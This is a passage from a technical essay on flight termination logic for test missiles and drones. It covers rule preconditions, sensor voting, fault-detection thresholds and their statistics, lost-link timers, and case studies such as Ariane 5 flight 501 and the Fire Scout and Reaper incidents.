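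A tumbling missile can stay inside its corridor for a while, so a termination unit that checks only position may not respond. The General Atomics design adds a gyroscope inside the unit and compares the vehicle's pitch and yaw rates with a maximum. The designer can limit each rate separately or limit the combined rate, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the limit is 30 degrees a second, a missile that pitches at 25 and yaws at 25 passes both separate checks but fails the combined one, because its combined rate is about 35.

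The Range Commanders Council's standard gives a different reason for ending erratic flight. The motion may damage the termination system, so the unit has to act while it still can. The standard adds that even a satellite receiver can reveal tumbling, because a tumbling vehicle's thrust points in all directions in turn and cancels out, so the predicted impact point stops moving.

A gyroscope alone cannot distinguish the start of a tumble from an intended hard turn, and anti-ship missiles and interceptors turn hard by design. The instability rule therefore has to apply only in some phases of the flight.

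### Combining the rules

In the NASA system, a rule can end the flight or set a flag to record that an expected event, such as lift-off or engine burnout, has happened. Other rules can use the flag as a precondition. A simple rule set for the missile in the example, with invented figures, might look like this:

| Rule | When it applies | What triggers it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster burnout | After launch | Forward acceleration drops below a set value | Sets the "cruising" flag |
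| Boundary | After launch | Predicted impact point comes within 350 m of the boundary | Termination |
| Checkpoint | While cruising | Missile has not crossed the gate 90 seconds after launch | Termination |
| Instability | While cruising, outside planned turns | Combined pitch and yaw rate exceeds 40° a second | Termination |
| Green time | After launch | No valid position for longer than the green time | Termination |

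Preconditions prevent false terminations, but they can also make the system miss a real failure. If the burnout rule never sets its flag, the checkpoint and instability rules never apply, and a missile that tumbles inside its boundary keeps flying. Flags can also be set too early. According to NASA's slides, this happened on the Falcon 1 when bad data from one satellite receiver affected how one of the two processors registered first-stage burnout and second-stage ignition. Any rule that depended on those flags would have started at the wrong time on that processor.

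The system also has to turn a violation into a command. Bull and Lanzi used a timer that counts up while any rule shows a violation and counts down to a minimum of zero while none does. The system arms when the timer passes one preset value and terminates when it passes another. They ruled out acting on a single data point, and they were wary of a plain persistence timer because it resets whenever the vehicle recovers.

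Suppose the system terminates a flight when its timer reaches 0.5 seconds. A missile breaks a limit for 0.3 seconds, recovers for 0.1 and breaks it again for 0.3. The timer reaches 0.3, drops to 0.2 and climbs to 0.5, and the system terminates the flight. A timer that reset on each recovery would never get past 0.3, so a missile that kept wobbling like this could fly on indefinitely. The NASA timer also has a cap. Without one, the timer would take as long to count back down to zero after a violation as the violation had lasted.

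### Loading the limits

Rewriting the software for every flight would be slow and risky, so the NASA team kept the program the same and put everything specific to the mission in a separate, human-readable file. The file holds the boundaries, gates, tables, time limits and the preconditions that link the rules. The program that interprets it had about 5,500 lines of code, according to Tech Briefs.

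Later units follow the same plan. General Atomics describes a core safety program that range safety professionals can develop and certify for a government body, and that each manufacturer then builds into its own hardware. The mission data load file supplies the rules for the flight. Simpson notes that the responsible range safety authorities configure these rules for each operation. The Range Commanders Council's standard allows a programme to fly only logic that those authorities have approved.

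Once a range has certified the core program, reviewers can concentrate on a much shorter file written in terms they use every day. Mistakes also tend to be in this file. If someone swaps two digits in a coordinate, the unit will enforce the wrong boundary, so ranges verify the loaded data before flight.

### Redundancy and voting

Even a perfect rule is useless if its data is wrong, so the Range Commanders Council's standard, RCC 319, requires at least two adequate and independent tracking sources before launch. Its companion, RCC 324, covers the tracking equipment and was written mainly for satellite and inertial navigation. It requires that no single failure produce undetectable false position data. The council makes RCC 324 available only to its members. RCC 319 warns that RCC 324 was not written for safety-critical uses, and tells ranges to tighten its requirements when an onboard unit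 will make the termination decision.

Satellite and inertial navigation make a good pair because they fail for different reasons. A satellite receiver is accurate but can lose its signal, while inertial sensors need no signal but become less accurate over time. The standard calls for more caution in pairing two inertial systems, since both could start from the same wrong alignment and then give matching but wrong positions for the whole flight.

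Someone must decide in advance which source to believe when the sources disagree. We can roughly estimate how much this choice matters by assuming that each source wrongly shows a violation on one flight in 1,000, misses one real violation in 1,000, and fails independently of the others.

| Sources that must show a violation | False terminations per million normal flights | Missed terminations per million real violations |
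|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 2,000 | 1 |
| Both of two | 1 | 2,000 |
| Two of three | 3 | 3 |

The standard follows the first row. If one valid source shows the vehicle on its planned path and the other shows a violation, the unit must terminate the flight. This puts public safety ahead of the programme's interests. If the sources disagree but neither shows a violation, the flight continues.

Adding a third source reduces both errors. The General Atomics design requires at least half of the active sensors to indicate termination, so one is enough when two are active, and two are needed when three are active. NASA's prototype used votes from processors instead of sensors. According to NASA's slides, a majority or a tie could end the flight. Before lift-off, every processor had to agree that the rocket was ready to launch.

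The standard allows the opposite choice for faults in the termination equipment. Two command receivers can each have a fail-safe circuit that responds to low voltage or a lost signal from the ground. If the designer connects the receivers, a working receiver sends an inhibit signal to the other, and neither circuit ends the flight until both have detected a fault. The vehicle need not be destroyed when only one receiver fails, because the other can still carry out an operator's command.

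Whether the unit ends a flight can depend on which position sources it accepts. Under the standard, an inertial system whose position jumps unrealistically is inadequate, and the unit can continue with one adequate source. If the unit accepted the jump as valid, it could calculate that the vehicle had crossed the boundary and end the flight. NASA's software compared the sensors and rejected any that fell outside the main group. This works well against one bad sensor, but if two satellite receivers had the same error, they would form the main group and the software would reject a correct inertial system.

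The table also assumes that the three sources fail independently, which is optimistic. Suppose that one in twenty of each source's errors affects all three at once. Two-of-three voting then gives about 53 false terminations per million flights instead of three, and 50 of them come from the shared fault, which adding a fourth or fifth copy would not prevent.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

The best-known case of identical copies failing together is the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996. The rocket had two inertial units with the same hardware and software. One supplied the guidance data and the other was on standby. According to *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the report of the inquiry chaired by Lions, the standby unit shut down about 37 seconds after the ignition sequence started, and the active unit shut down about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason.

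The fault was in a routine that aligned the units before launch. It did nothing useful after lift-off, but on the older Ariane 4 it had kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the crew could restart a late countdown quickly. Ariane 5 did not need this, but the designers kept it so that the two rockets would share software. The routine converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit.

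Engineers had found seven variables that could overflow in this way. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and believed those three were physically limited or had a large margin, which was true on Ariane 4. The partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification, so nobody tested the units against it.

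The flight could have survived the overflow, but the specification required a unit to shut down after any software error. That rule is sensible if errors come from random hardware faults and the spare is healthy, but here it switched off two healthy units. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket turned so sharply that it began to break up.

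Lions blames a habit of planning only for random failures. The board recommended treating software as faulty until the best available methods had shown it to be correct, and having every sensor keep sending its best estimate. A termination unit can use an estimate from a faulty sensor only if the estimate is labelled as such, since otherwise the unit might accept a bad position as valid.

The termination system on flight 501 worked. When the boosters tore away from the main stage, the broken links triggered the self-destruct charges, about four kilometres up and one kilometre from the launch pad. The debris fell on some 12 square kilometres of mangrove swamp and savanna. The trigger did not depend on position, speed or attitude data from the failed units. A termination computer that used those units to track the rocket would have lost both sources at almost the same moment.

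Identical termination units could fail in the same way. Under the Range Commanders Council's standard, a unit that detects its own failure should declare itself unhealthy if another is still working, and must end the flight if it is the last one. An overflow like Ariane's would disable the units one after another until the last terminated a sound vehicle. On a test range, usually only the missile would be lost. It would be worse if the units kept running with the same error in their impact point calculations, because neither would detect a failure and both would report that the vehicle was safe.

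The standard forbids any credible software fault that could disable all the copies, but it accepts compliance with a software development standard as the way to meet this requirement and doesn't require different software in each copy. Different software might not have prevented the Ariane 5 failure, because two teams working from a specification without the new trajectory could have made the same assumption. The standard also suggests a separate circuit that terminates the flight if a processor stops working normally. NASA's prototype included part of this design, since its software had to produce a steady train of pulses for an independent circuit to monitor. Such a circuit can detect that a processor has crashed, but not that a processor running normally is producing wrong results.

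### What fixed rules can and cannot express

People can read, check and agree on fixed rules before a flight. A range safety officer and a missile programme can argue over a line on a map weeks in advance, then test whether the unit enforces it. Fixed rules also always produce the same decision from the same data. After the Falcon 1 flight, the NASA team could tell from the telemetry which rule had led to the termination command. Knowing which rule was responsible makes it much easier to decide whether that rule was right.

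Judgement is harder to write as rules. Most ranges tell their officers to end a flight that is obviously erratic, but let them decide what counts as erratic. Bull and Lanzi argued that software could replicate these decisions. NASA was more guarded in later slides, which stated that the system needed to "emulate a Range Safety officer's mind" and that no requirements for this existed. The Falcon 1 flight is encouraging but limited evidence, because it was only one failure and the team had written its rules without consulting the range.

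Several rules also assume a planned route. The Range Commanders Council's standard requires termination if a vehicle is too far off course to accomplish its mission. This is clear enough for a space rocket that can no longer reach orbit, but for a drone that searches an area and picks its own path, almost any position could be part of the mission. Gates and corridors are much less useful for such a drone, though boundaries and green time still work.

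A boundary also treats all places on the same side of it alike. The earlier calculation for an armed drone over a suburb favoured disarming the warhead and flying on to farmland. A rule-writer could express that only by adding population maps, engine data and more preconditions. Each addition makes the rules harder to check. Ten yes-or-no flags have 1,024 possible combinations, too many for a committee to discuss individually.

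Rules loaded before launch also cannot account for what people on the ground learn afterwards. If a ferry strays into the cleared area during a test, the range officer can keep a failing missile away from it as long as the command link works. An onboard unit with no link will still treat the area as empty.

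## Setting the thresholds

Someone has to choose the threshold for every fixed rule. The instability rule in the last example ended the flight at a combined rate of 40 degrees a second. A limit of 30 would react to a tumble sooner but might also end a healthy flight in rough air, while a limit of 60 would tolerate rough air but react later to a real tumble. Designers use statistics to estimate how many false and missed terminations to expect at each limit.

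### Residuals

A limit usually works better on a residual than on a raw measurement. The residual is r = y − ŷ, where y is the sensor's measurement and ŷ is a model's prediction. For example, a pitch rate of 35 degrees a second is abnormal in level flight but normal in a planned hard turn. If the model includes the autopilot's commands, the residual is close to zero in the planned turn and large in a tumble.

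The residual is never exactly zero, because sensors are noisy and models are imperfect. In the simplest case, healthy residuals follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and a fault shifts the mean by μ. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives the standard formulas for this case. With limits at ±γ, the chance that a healthy residual crosses a limit is 2Q(γ/σ), where Q(x) is the chance that a Gaussian variable lies more than x standard deviations above its mean. For a faulty residual, the chance is Q((γ − μ)/σ) + Q((γ + μ)/σ).

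For an invented fault that shifts the residual by 4σ, the formulas give these results:

| Limit | Healthy readings that cross it | Faulty readings that stay inside it |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| 3σ | 0.27% | 16% |
| 4σ | 0.006% | 50% |
| 5σ | 0.00006% | 84% |

Raising the limit from 3σ to 4σ cuts false crossings by a factor of more than 40 but triples the misses. To reduce both, the designer needs a quieter sensor or a more accurate model. If σ were half as large, the same fault would be an 8σ shift, and a 4σ limit would miss about one faulty reading in 30,000.

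### Two common tests

The normalised squared residual test computes d = r²/S, where r is the residual and S is the residual's expected variance, and triggers when d exceeds a limit. *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) describes d as the number of squared standard deviations between the residual and zero. For a single measurement, a limit of 9 is the same as a three-sigma limit. For several measurements at once, r becomes a list of residuals, S becomes a matrix that includes how they vary together, and the formula becomes d = rᵀS⁻¹r. The limit then comes from the chi-square distribution, which describes sums of squared Gaussian values. Healthy readings from two sensors would exceed a limit of 9 about 1.1% of the time, so the limit must rise to 11.8 to keep false triggers at the single-measurement rate of 0.27%.

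The test depends heavily on S. Suppose a position residual is 60 metres. If the model's expected error is 10 metres, d is 36 and the test triggers. If the expected error has grown to 40 metres because the vehicle has flown on inertial sensors for a while, d is only 2.25 and the test does not trigger. A large expected error can therefore prevent the test from detecting a fault.

*Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) handles this by suspending new fault declarations while the model's uncertainty is above a limit. A weapon cannot wait indefinitely, so its designer would need something like the green-time rule to end the suspension. The same paper labels a robot "suspect" after a set number of consecutive threshold crossings and "faulty" after a larger number. A termination unit could use the first label to disarm the warhead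 and the second to end the flight.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, is better at detecting small faults that last. It keeps a running total

C(n) = max(0, C(n−1) + r(n)/σ − k)

and triggers when the total passes a limit h. Each reading adds its residual, measured in standard deviations, minus a small allowance k. Healthy residuals average zero, so the allowance keeps pulling the total back down to zero. A fault that shifts the residual by more than the allowance pushes the total up a little with each reading, even if no single reading looks unusual. A second total with the sign reversed detects shifts in the other direction. NASA's up-and-down violation timer is a cruder version of this test, because it ignores how far the vehicle is past the limit.

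A cumulative sum can detect a small fault much sooner than a rule that counts consecutive threshold crossings. Suppose that a fault shifts the residual by only 1σ and the sensor takes 50 readings a second. A rule that needs five three-sigma crossings in a row would take more than a month, on average, to trigger. A cumulative sum with k = 0.5 and h = 15 would trigger in about 0.6 seconds. If the noise is Gaussian and the readings are independent, it would also run for more than 100 hours, on average, before a false alarm.

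Engineers call that last figure the average run length to a false alarm. According to *Quickest change detection for UAV-based sensing* (2025), theorists have studied its lower bound thoroughly. Designers need this bound most because it limits how often false alarms can occur, though only when the noise behaves as the theory assumes.

### Ten minutes of noise

A sensor taking 50 readings a second produces 30,000 in a ten-minute flight. With Gaussian noise, 0.27% of the readings from a healthy vehicle, or about 81, fall outside a three-sigma limit. A termination unit that acted on a single such reading would almost certainly destroy every vehicle it flew on, usually within the first half-minute.

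Requiring several threshold crossings in a row before termination appears to solve the problem of false triggers. If the readings are independent, the chance of n false crossings in a row is the chance of one raised to the power n.

| Crossings required in a row | Expected false triggers in ten minutes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.0006 |
| 5 | 0.000000004 |

Requiring five readings in a row past the threshold cuts the expected rate of false triggers to about four in a billion. Five readings take about 0.1 seconds, during which a missile flying at 250 metres a second travels 25 metres.

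The delay is that short only if the fault puts almost every reading past the limit, because one reading back inside it restarts the count. The persistence rule therefore makes small faults much harder to detect. On average, it takes 0.17 seconds to detect a fault that shifts the residual by 4σ, 1.2 seconds for a 3σ shift, and nearly four minutes for a 2σ shift.

The designer could instead keep acting on single readings and raise the limit, which would have to be about 5.1σ to keep false triggers to one in 100 flights. More sensors require a higher limit. The paper on orbital data centres finds that 100,000 sensor channels, each tested once a second, need a limit of about 6.8σ to keep false alerts to one every ten days. It warns that such limits can hide slowly developing faults, and recommends combining hard limits for immediate danger with persistence and rate-of-change rules for slower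 problems.

### When readings are not independent

The figure of four in a billion comes from multiplying five probabilities, which is valid only if the noise in each reading is independent of the noise in the one before. In flight it usually isn't, since a gust that lasts half a second, for example, affects 25 readings in a row.

Suppose that after one crossing, the next reading has an 80% chance of crossing too. The average number of crossings in ten minutes is still 81, but they now fall into about 16 clusters, of which between six and seven last for five readings or more. The result is six or seven false triggers per flight on average. Even if the chance of a repeat were only 10%, the average would be about 0.007 per flight, more than a million times the original estimate.

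In some published calculations, correlation between readings makes false alarms less likely. Hu and Seiler, in *Probability Bounds for False Alarm Analysis of Fault Detection Systems*, considered a detector that takes 100 readings a second and triggers if any one of them crosses a limit. They set the limit so that each reading had a one in 100 billion chance of crossing it. With independent readings, the chance of a false alarm was 3.6 in a million per hour. With very strong correlation, it fell to 4% of that. (Hu and Seiler later found an error in the paper's main theorem, but these figures come from a separate calculation.) Likewise, *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring* (2024), on satellite navigation, finds a false-alert probability per sample more than six times lower than the estimate that assumes independent samples.

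Both results are about the first crossing. Correlation groups the crossings into fewer clusters, so more flights have none. A designer who assumes independence will therefore overestimate false alarms for a rule that triggers on one crossing and underestimate them, perhaps enormously, for a rule that relies on false crossings being isolated.

Vibration can cause the same problem at regular intervals. A propeller turning at 3,060 revolutions a minute shakes the airframe 51 times a second. A sensor that samples 50 times a second catches each shake slightly later in its cycle, so the readings trace out a slow wave that repeats once a second. If the wave peaks at 4σ, it stays past a 3σ limit for about 11 readings at a time, twice a second. An analogue filter ahead of the sampler can remove the vibration from the signal, but no practical persistence requirement would make up for the filter's absence.

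The rule fails if a sensor gets stuck. If the sensor freezes at a value past the limit, every later reading will also be past the limit, so the fifth adds no information to the first. If it freezes at a normal value, the rule never triggers, whatever the vehicle does. Only a comparison with a different kind of sensor can reveal either problem.

For correlated noise, the designer can require a violation to last much longer than the disturbances. If gusts last half a second, the required duration might be two seconds, in which time a fast missile travels 500 metres. A short required duration can work well where false alarms are isolated, as most were in the drone logs examined in *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025).

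Designers can also measure the false-alarm rate instead of calculating it. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) describes simulating the system for a long time at each of many limits, recording the false alarms, and choosing a limit from the resulting table. This method accounts for the correlation, provided the simulated noise resembles the real noise. Flight tests alone could not confirm a rate of four in a billion, because one false trigger would be expected in about 230 million flights, or more than 4,000 years of flying.

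### Trade-offs measured on real flights

Hansen and Blanke (2014), in *Diagnosis of Airspeed Measurement Faults for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, used recordings from 18 flights of the Banshee, a military target drone. The Banshee has a single pitot tube, which measures airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air and can clog or ice up. In place of a second tube, they estimated airspeed in two ways, one using satellite ground speed and an estimate of the wind, and the other using the propeller's speed and thrust. The difference between the tube's reading and each estimate is called a residual.

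The software based both estimates partly on data from the tube itself, so a slow fault could have skewed them and kept the residuals small. To prevent this, the software stopped updating each estimate once its test output reached half the alarm limit.

The noise followed a Cauchy distribution, which looks similar to a Gaussian near the centre but produces extreme values far more often. If the middle half of the values spans the same range in both distributions, Cauchy noise crosses the Gaussian's three-sigma limit about 14% of the time, compared with 0.27% for Gaussian noise. In the ten-minute example, there would be about 4,200 crossings instead of 81, and doubling the limit would only halve that number.

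Hansen and Blanke therefore ran their test on healthy flights, fitted a curve to its output and set the limit from the curve. For the wind-based residual, they estimated a false-alarm probability of 0.003% per hour, or one false alarm in more than 30,000 hours. That is far more flying than 18 flights contain, so the estimate depends on the curve remaining accurate far beyond the data. It is also sensitive to the weather, because the scale of the noise varied from flight to flight. If a windy day doubled that scale, their formula would give about 4% per hour, more than a thousand times as high.

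The evidence on detection is more limited because it comes from only one recorded fault. When that drone's airspeed tube clogged, the autopilot kept the indicated airspeed steady while the drone flew faster and faster, so a limit on indicated airspeed would not have detected the fault. The wind-based test triggered 64 seconds after the first signs of the fault and about 130 seconds before the drone went out of control. Between the estimated start of the fault and the point where an operator could no longer have saved the drone, 85% of the test's values were above its limit.

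They also added artificial faults to recordings of healthy flights. The wind-based test could not reliably detect a sudden error smaller than 6.5 metres a second, about 13% of the drone's speed, so the autopilot would have to tolerate errors below that.

The system was meant to warn an operator on the ground, who could stop the engine and release a parachute, and 130 seconds is plenty of time for that. It would be less suitable for guarding a boundary, because a drone flying at about 50 metres a second covers more than three kilometres in the 64 seconds before the alarm. The recordings also showed how a persistence rule could fail. When the failing drone manoeuvred hard, the incorrect airspeed reading briefly matched the estimates and the residual passed through zero, which would have restarted a simple count.

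Khushivant (2026), in *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection*, measured the trade-off over a range of limits. The data came from 18 flights of a six-rotor drone: six healthy, six with 5% damage to a propeller blade and six with 10% damage. Khushivant tested each flight using models fitted to the other 17. Each decision used about 1.3 seconds of motion-sensor data. The main test compared how well models of healthy and damaged flight matched that data.

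| Damaged periods detected | False alarms, model comparison | False alarms, CUSUM baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20.4% | 55.1% |
| 90% | 46.0% | 72.1% |
| 95% | 69.4% | 85.0% |

Raising detection from 80% to 95% more than triples the false alarms of the better test. Khushivant also claims detection rates of 93% for the heavier damage and 81% for the lighter at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but these are hard to reconcile with the figures in the table.

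Even the 80% setting would produce too many false alarms to trigger termination directly. The periods overlap, so a healthy ten-minute flight contains about 900 decisions, of which about 180 would be false alarms. Khushivant got better results by declaring a fault only if more than half of a flight's periods indicated one. This test caught all 12 damaged flights and wrongly flagged one of the six healthy ones, which had unusually strong vibration throughout. However, it needs data from the whole flight, so it cannot trigger termination during the flight.

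A running cumulative sum also caught all 12 damaged flights, but it eventually triggered on all six healthy ones. Khushivant attributes these false alarms to the lack of a reset. A healthy flight whose residual stayed slightly above the allowance would also cause them, because the total would keep climbing. Khushivant recommends using the main test to alert a person, not to trigger emergency manoeuvres automatically.

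### What each error costs

Where to set the limit depends on how bad each kind of error is, which none of these measurements can show. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses lift doors as an example. Doors that fail to detect a person are dangerous, but doors that reopen for no reason are only a nuisance because people can take the stairs.

Let p be the probability that the vehicle has a dangerous fault, given everything the sensors show. Let C_false be the cost of a false termination and C_missed the cost of a missed one. Terminating is a mistake only if the vehicle is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Flying on is a mistake only if the vehicle is faulty, so its expected cost is p × C_missed. Terminating is the cheaper choice when

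(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_missed, or p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this rule for classification in general, and Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, show how it extends to cases where correct decisions also have costs. In those cases, C_false is the extra cost of terminating a healthy vehicle compared with letting it fly on, and C_missed is the extra cost of letting a faulty vehicle fly on compared with terminating it. This matters for weapons because even a correct termination drops wreckage that can injure people or damage property.

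The table below applies the rule to a drone in three places. The costs are invented and given in multiples of the drone's value. The last column converts each probability into a limit on a single residual reading, assuming a fault raises the residual by 4σ and the drone had a 1% chance of being faulty before the reading.

| Where the drone is | C_false | C_missed | Terminate if p exceeds | Limit |
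|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over open sea, with no land in range | 1 | 0.25 | 80% | 3.5σ |
| Over the sea, heading for a city | 1 | 199 | 0.5% | 1.8σ |
| Already over the city | 101 | 100 | 50% | 3.2σ |

The limit is μ/2 + (σ²/μ) × ln[(1 − π)C_false / (πC_missed)], where π is the probability, before the reading is seen, that there is a fault. This limit applies to a single decision. A unit that tests 50 readings a second would need a higher limit, or a rule that readings must stay above the limit for a set time.

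With no land in range, a faulty drone can do little harm, so the unit should be fairly sure of a fault before destroying it. As the drone approaches the city, a small suspicion of a fault is enough to justify termination. Over the city, the threshold rises again because termination would also cause harm. The table assumes that a terminated drone does 100 units of harm on the ground there and a faulty one that flies on does 200. If flying on would do no more harm than termination, C_missed would be zero or less and the unit should never terminate the drone there.

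The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), the American aviation regulator's guidance for commercial space launches, requires the operator to end a flight or let it continue, whichever carries the lower risk. This can mean letting a failing vehicle fly on until it reaches a place where ending the flight would reduce the risk. Limits become stricter before the vehicle crosses a coastline. If a critical measurement such as tank pressure is outside its expected range when the vehicle is about to start flying over a populated area, the operator must end the flight there. Analysts typically widen the expected range by 20% to allow for uncertainty.

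The rules base their thresholds on conditional expected casualties, the average number of people a failure would kill or seriously injure if it happened, rather than on a monetary value for life. Above one in 100, the vehicle needs a highly reliable termination system, and the FAA accepts the Range Commanders Council's standard as a way to comply. A less demanding standard applies between one in 1,000 and one in 100, a range the FAA has found typical of remote launch sites and sparsely populated routes. The regulation, published in the eCFR, does not require a termination system if no foreseeable failure would exceed one in 1,000.

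If the armed drone in the earlier suburb example crashed disarmed, it would cause 0.1 expected casualties in the suburb and 0.001 on the farmland. Under the launch rules' figures, it would need the most reliable kind of system over the suburb and none over the farmland. If it crashed with its warhead live, the farmland figure would also be 0.1.

Somebody still has to choose the costs or the casualty limits, and the people affected will disagree. A programme manager with one prototype left and a mayor whose town lies under the flight path would give very different values for C_false / C_missed. Statistical analysis cannot resolve their disagreement, but the formula shows that it is about this ratio.

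### How rare faults are

The probability p also depends on how common faults are. Suppose that one vehicle in 100 develops a dangerous fault, that the unit detects 99% of these faults, and that it wrongly terminates 1% of healthy flights. In 10,000 flights, it terminates 99 of the 100 faulty vehicles and 99 of the 9,900 healthy ones. Although the unit is right 99% of the time, half of the vehicles it terminates are healthy.

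The same unit gives very different results on vehicles that fail more or less often. All of these figures are illustrations.

| Vehicles with a dangerous fault | Correct terminations per 10,000 flights | False terminations per 10,000 flights | Share of terminations that hit healthy vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 990 | 90 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 91% |

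The first row might describe an early prototype and the last a mature weapon in service. A unit that works well on a test range may therefore be unwelcome in combat for statistical as well as practical reasons.

A limit can be right even when a high share of the terminations it triggers are false. If half of the triggers are genuine, p is 50% when the unit triggers. Termination is then clearly right for the drone heading towards a city, where p needs to be only 0.5%. Over open sea, where p needs to be 80%, the unit should wait for more evidence.

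A designer can use the same figures to compare two limits. Suppose a higher limit reduces false terminations from 1% to 0.1% of healthy flights, but also reduces detection from 99% to 95%. With one faulty vehicle in 100, this saves about 89 healthy vehicles per 10,000 flights and misses four more faulty ones. The higher limit is better only if a missed termination does less than about 22 times as much harm as a false one.

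Elkan also gives a formula for updating p when the fault rate changes. For a weapon with one fault in 1,000, it converts the middle row's 50% to about 9%, which matches the last row. But the formula assumes that healthy and faulty vehicles still produce the same kinds of readings as before. A weapon that moves from a desert range to a winter battlefield meets different weather, rougher handling and perhaps deliberately false navigation signals. Any of these can make a healthy vehicle's residuals look like a fault, so the 1% false-alarm rate measured on the range no longer applies.

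## What to do when the control link is lost

When the control link is lost, the termination logic can measure only how long it has been lost, whereas the thresholds in the previous examples apply to quantities such as pitch rate or position. The loss is also weak evidence of danger, because a healthy drone may have flown behind a hill. An enemy may also be jamming the drone (drowning out its radio signal so that the receiver gets nothing usable), and the onboard system may be unable to distinguish the two cases.

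### From silence to a stored action

Lost-link logic usually begins by detecting that messages from the operator's equipment have stopped arriving. The equipment sends a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, even when there is no order to give. If ten heartbeats should arrive every second, one missing heartbeat isn't enough to show that the link is lost, so the logic might declare a loss after a full second without a valid one. It has to check the messages themselves and not just signal strength, because a jammer also produces a strong signal.

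After losing the link, the vehicle waits, holding its course or circling. Many dropouts end by themselves, for example when a drone finishes a turn that had put its wing between the antenna and the satellite.

If the link stays down, the vehicle tries to reconnect. It can switch to a second antenna or radio, climb until the ground station is back above the horizon, or fly back to the last place where the link worked. Flying back helps if a hill is blocking the signal, but not if the transmitter on the ground is broken.

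If none of this works, the logic starts a stored action, such as returning to base, circling, destroying the vehicle or carrying on. Designers can put several actions in sequence. A surveillance drone might hold its course for ten seconds, climb for two minutes, circle for ten minutes and then fly home, or come down in a chosen empty area if it runs short of fuel.

The right stored action changes during the flight. A route home that was clear at take-off may cross a mountain or closed airspace three hours later. The crew has to keep updating the stored action while the link works, because nobody can correct it after the link fails.

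The logic also needs a rule for when the link returns. If one valid message resets a 30-second timer, a link that delivers one message every 29 seconds will keep the timer from running out, although no operator could steer a vehicle that way. The designer can require several seconds of steady contact before the timer resets, or use a timer that counts down gradually, like the one in NASA's prototype.

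### How long to wait

Suppose that 99% of harmless link outages end within 30 seconds, and that a typical flight has 20 of them. A timer that destroys the vehicle after 30 seconds without a link would act on one harmless outage in 100. If the outages are independent, the chance that a flight survives all 20 is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the timer would wrongly end about 18% of flights.

To cut that to 1%, the designer needs a timer that only one harmless outage in 2,000 would outlast. The timer's length depends on how common long outages are. The table compares two cases that both fit the 99% figure. In the first, the chance that an outage is still going halves every 4.5 seconds. In the second, it halves each time the elapsed time doubles.

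| Destruct timer | Flights falsely ended if long outages are rare | Flights falsely ended if long outages are common | Distance flown at 50 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 18% | 18% | 1.5 km |
| 1 minute | 0.2% | 9.5% | 3 km |
| 5 minutes | Almost none | 2% | 15 km |
| 10 minutes | Almost none | 1% | 30 km |

A one-minute timer is more than enough in the first case, but the second requires ten minutes, during which a stray drone could cross a county. The designer cannot tell which case applies from records of ordinary short dropouts. A hundred test flights would contain about 2,000 outages, and the designer should expect only one to outlast the required timer.

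Long outages also tend to cluster, since a drone that spends an afternoon among mountains will have several. The average flight in this example has 0.2 outages longer than 30 seconds. If they always came in groups of four on the same flight, the 30-second timer would end 5% of flights instead of 18%. But the mountain flights would almost never finish, and testing only over flat desert would not reveal this.

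A single timer for the whole flight is therefore a poor compromise. The green-time rule for missing tracking data would also work better for a lost link. It would let a drone travelling at 50 metres a second, 20 kilometres inside its boundary, fly without a link for more than six minutes, provided its position was reliable when the link failed.

### Three vehicles that lost contact

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in southern Maryland when the control link failed. The helicopter was programmed to return to the airfield if that happened. Instead it flew about 23 miles north-northwest and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. The Navy attributed this to a software problem that kept the aircraft from following its lost-link procedure. Operators switched to another ground control station, regained the link and landed the helicopter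 safely.

In this case the stored action failed, but reconnecting worked. A short destruct timer would have brought down a recoverable helicopter in Maryland. But if the second ground station had not made contact, the helicopter would have kept flying in some of the most closely guarded airspace in the world, with no working instruction to end the flight. Crews rarely use stored actions, so a software fault in one can go unnoticed until the link fails.

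On 13 September 2009, the crew of an armed US Air Force MQ-9 Reaper lost control of it over Afghanistan, and it held a course that would have taken it north out of the country. The Air Force announced that one of its crewed aircraft had brought the Reaper down in a remote area. According to later accounts, an F-15E hit the drone's engine with a missile, and the Reaper's crew then regained the link and steered it into a mountain.

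The fighter served the same purpose as a flight termination system on a test range, with the advantage that a person could look at the ground below before firing. But it had to be close enough to reach the drone before it crossed the border. An air force that flies dozens of drones at once cannot keep a fighter near each of them, and it would soon run out of fighters if many links were jammed or lost on the same night.

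The link from the vehicle to the ground can also fail. On 25 May 2017 the American company Rocket Lab launched its first Electron rocket from New Zealand. Four minutes into the flight, at an altitude of 224 kilometres, range safety officials stopped receiving usable position data and followed their procedures by shutting down the engine. Rocket Lab's investigation, which the FAA oversaw, found that the rocket had been working properly and was on course for orbit. A contractor had left forward error correction switched off in its ground equipment. This technique adds extra bits to a message so that the receiver can repair damaged ones, and without it the position data was too corrupted to use.

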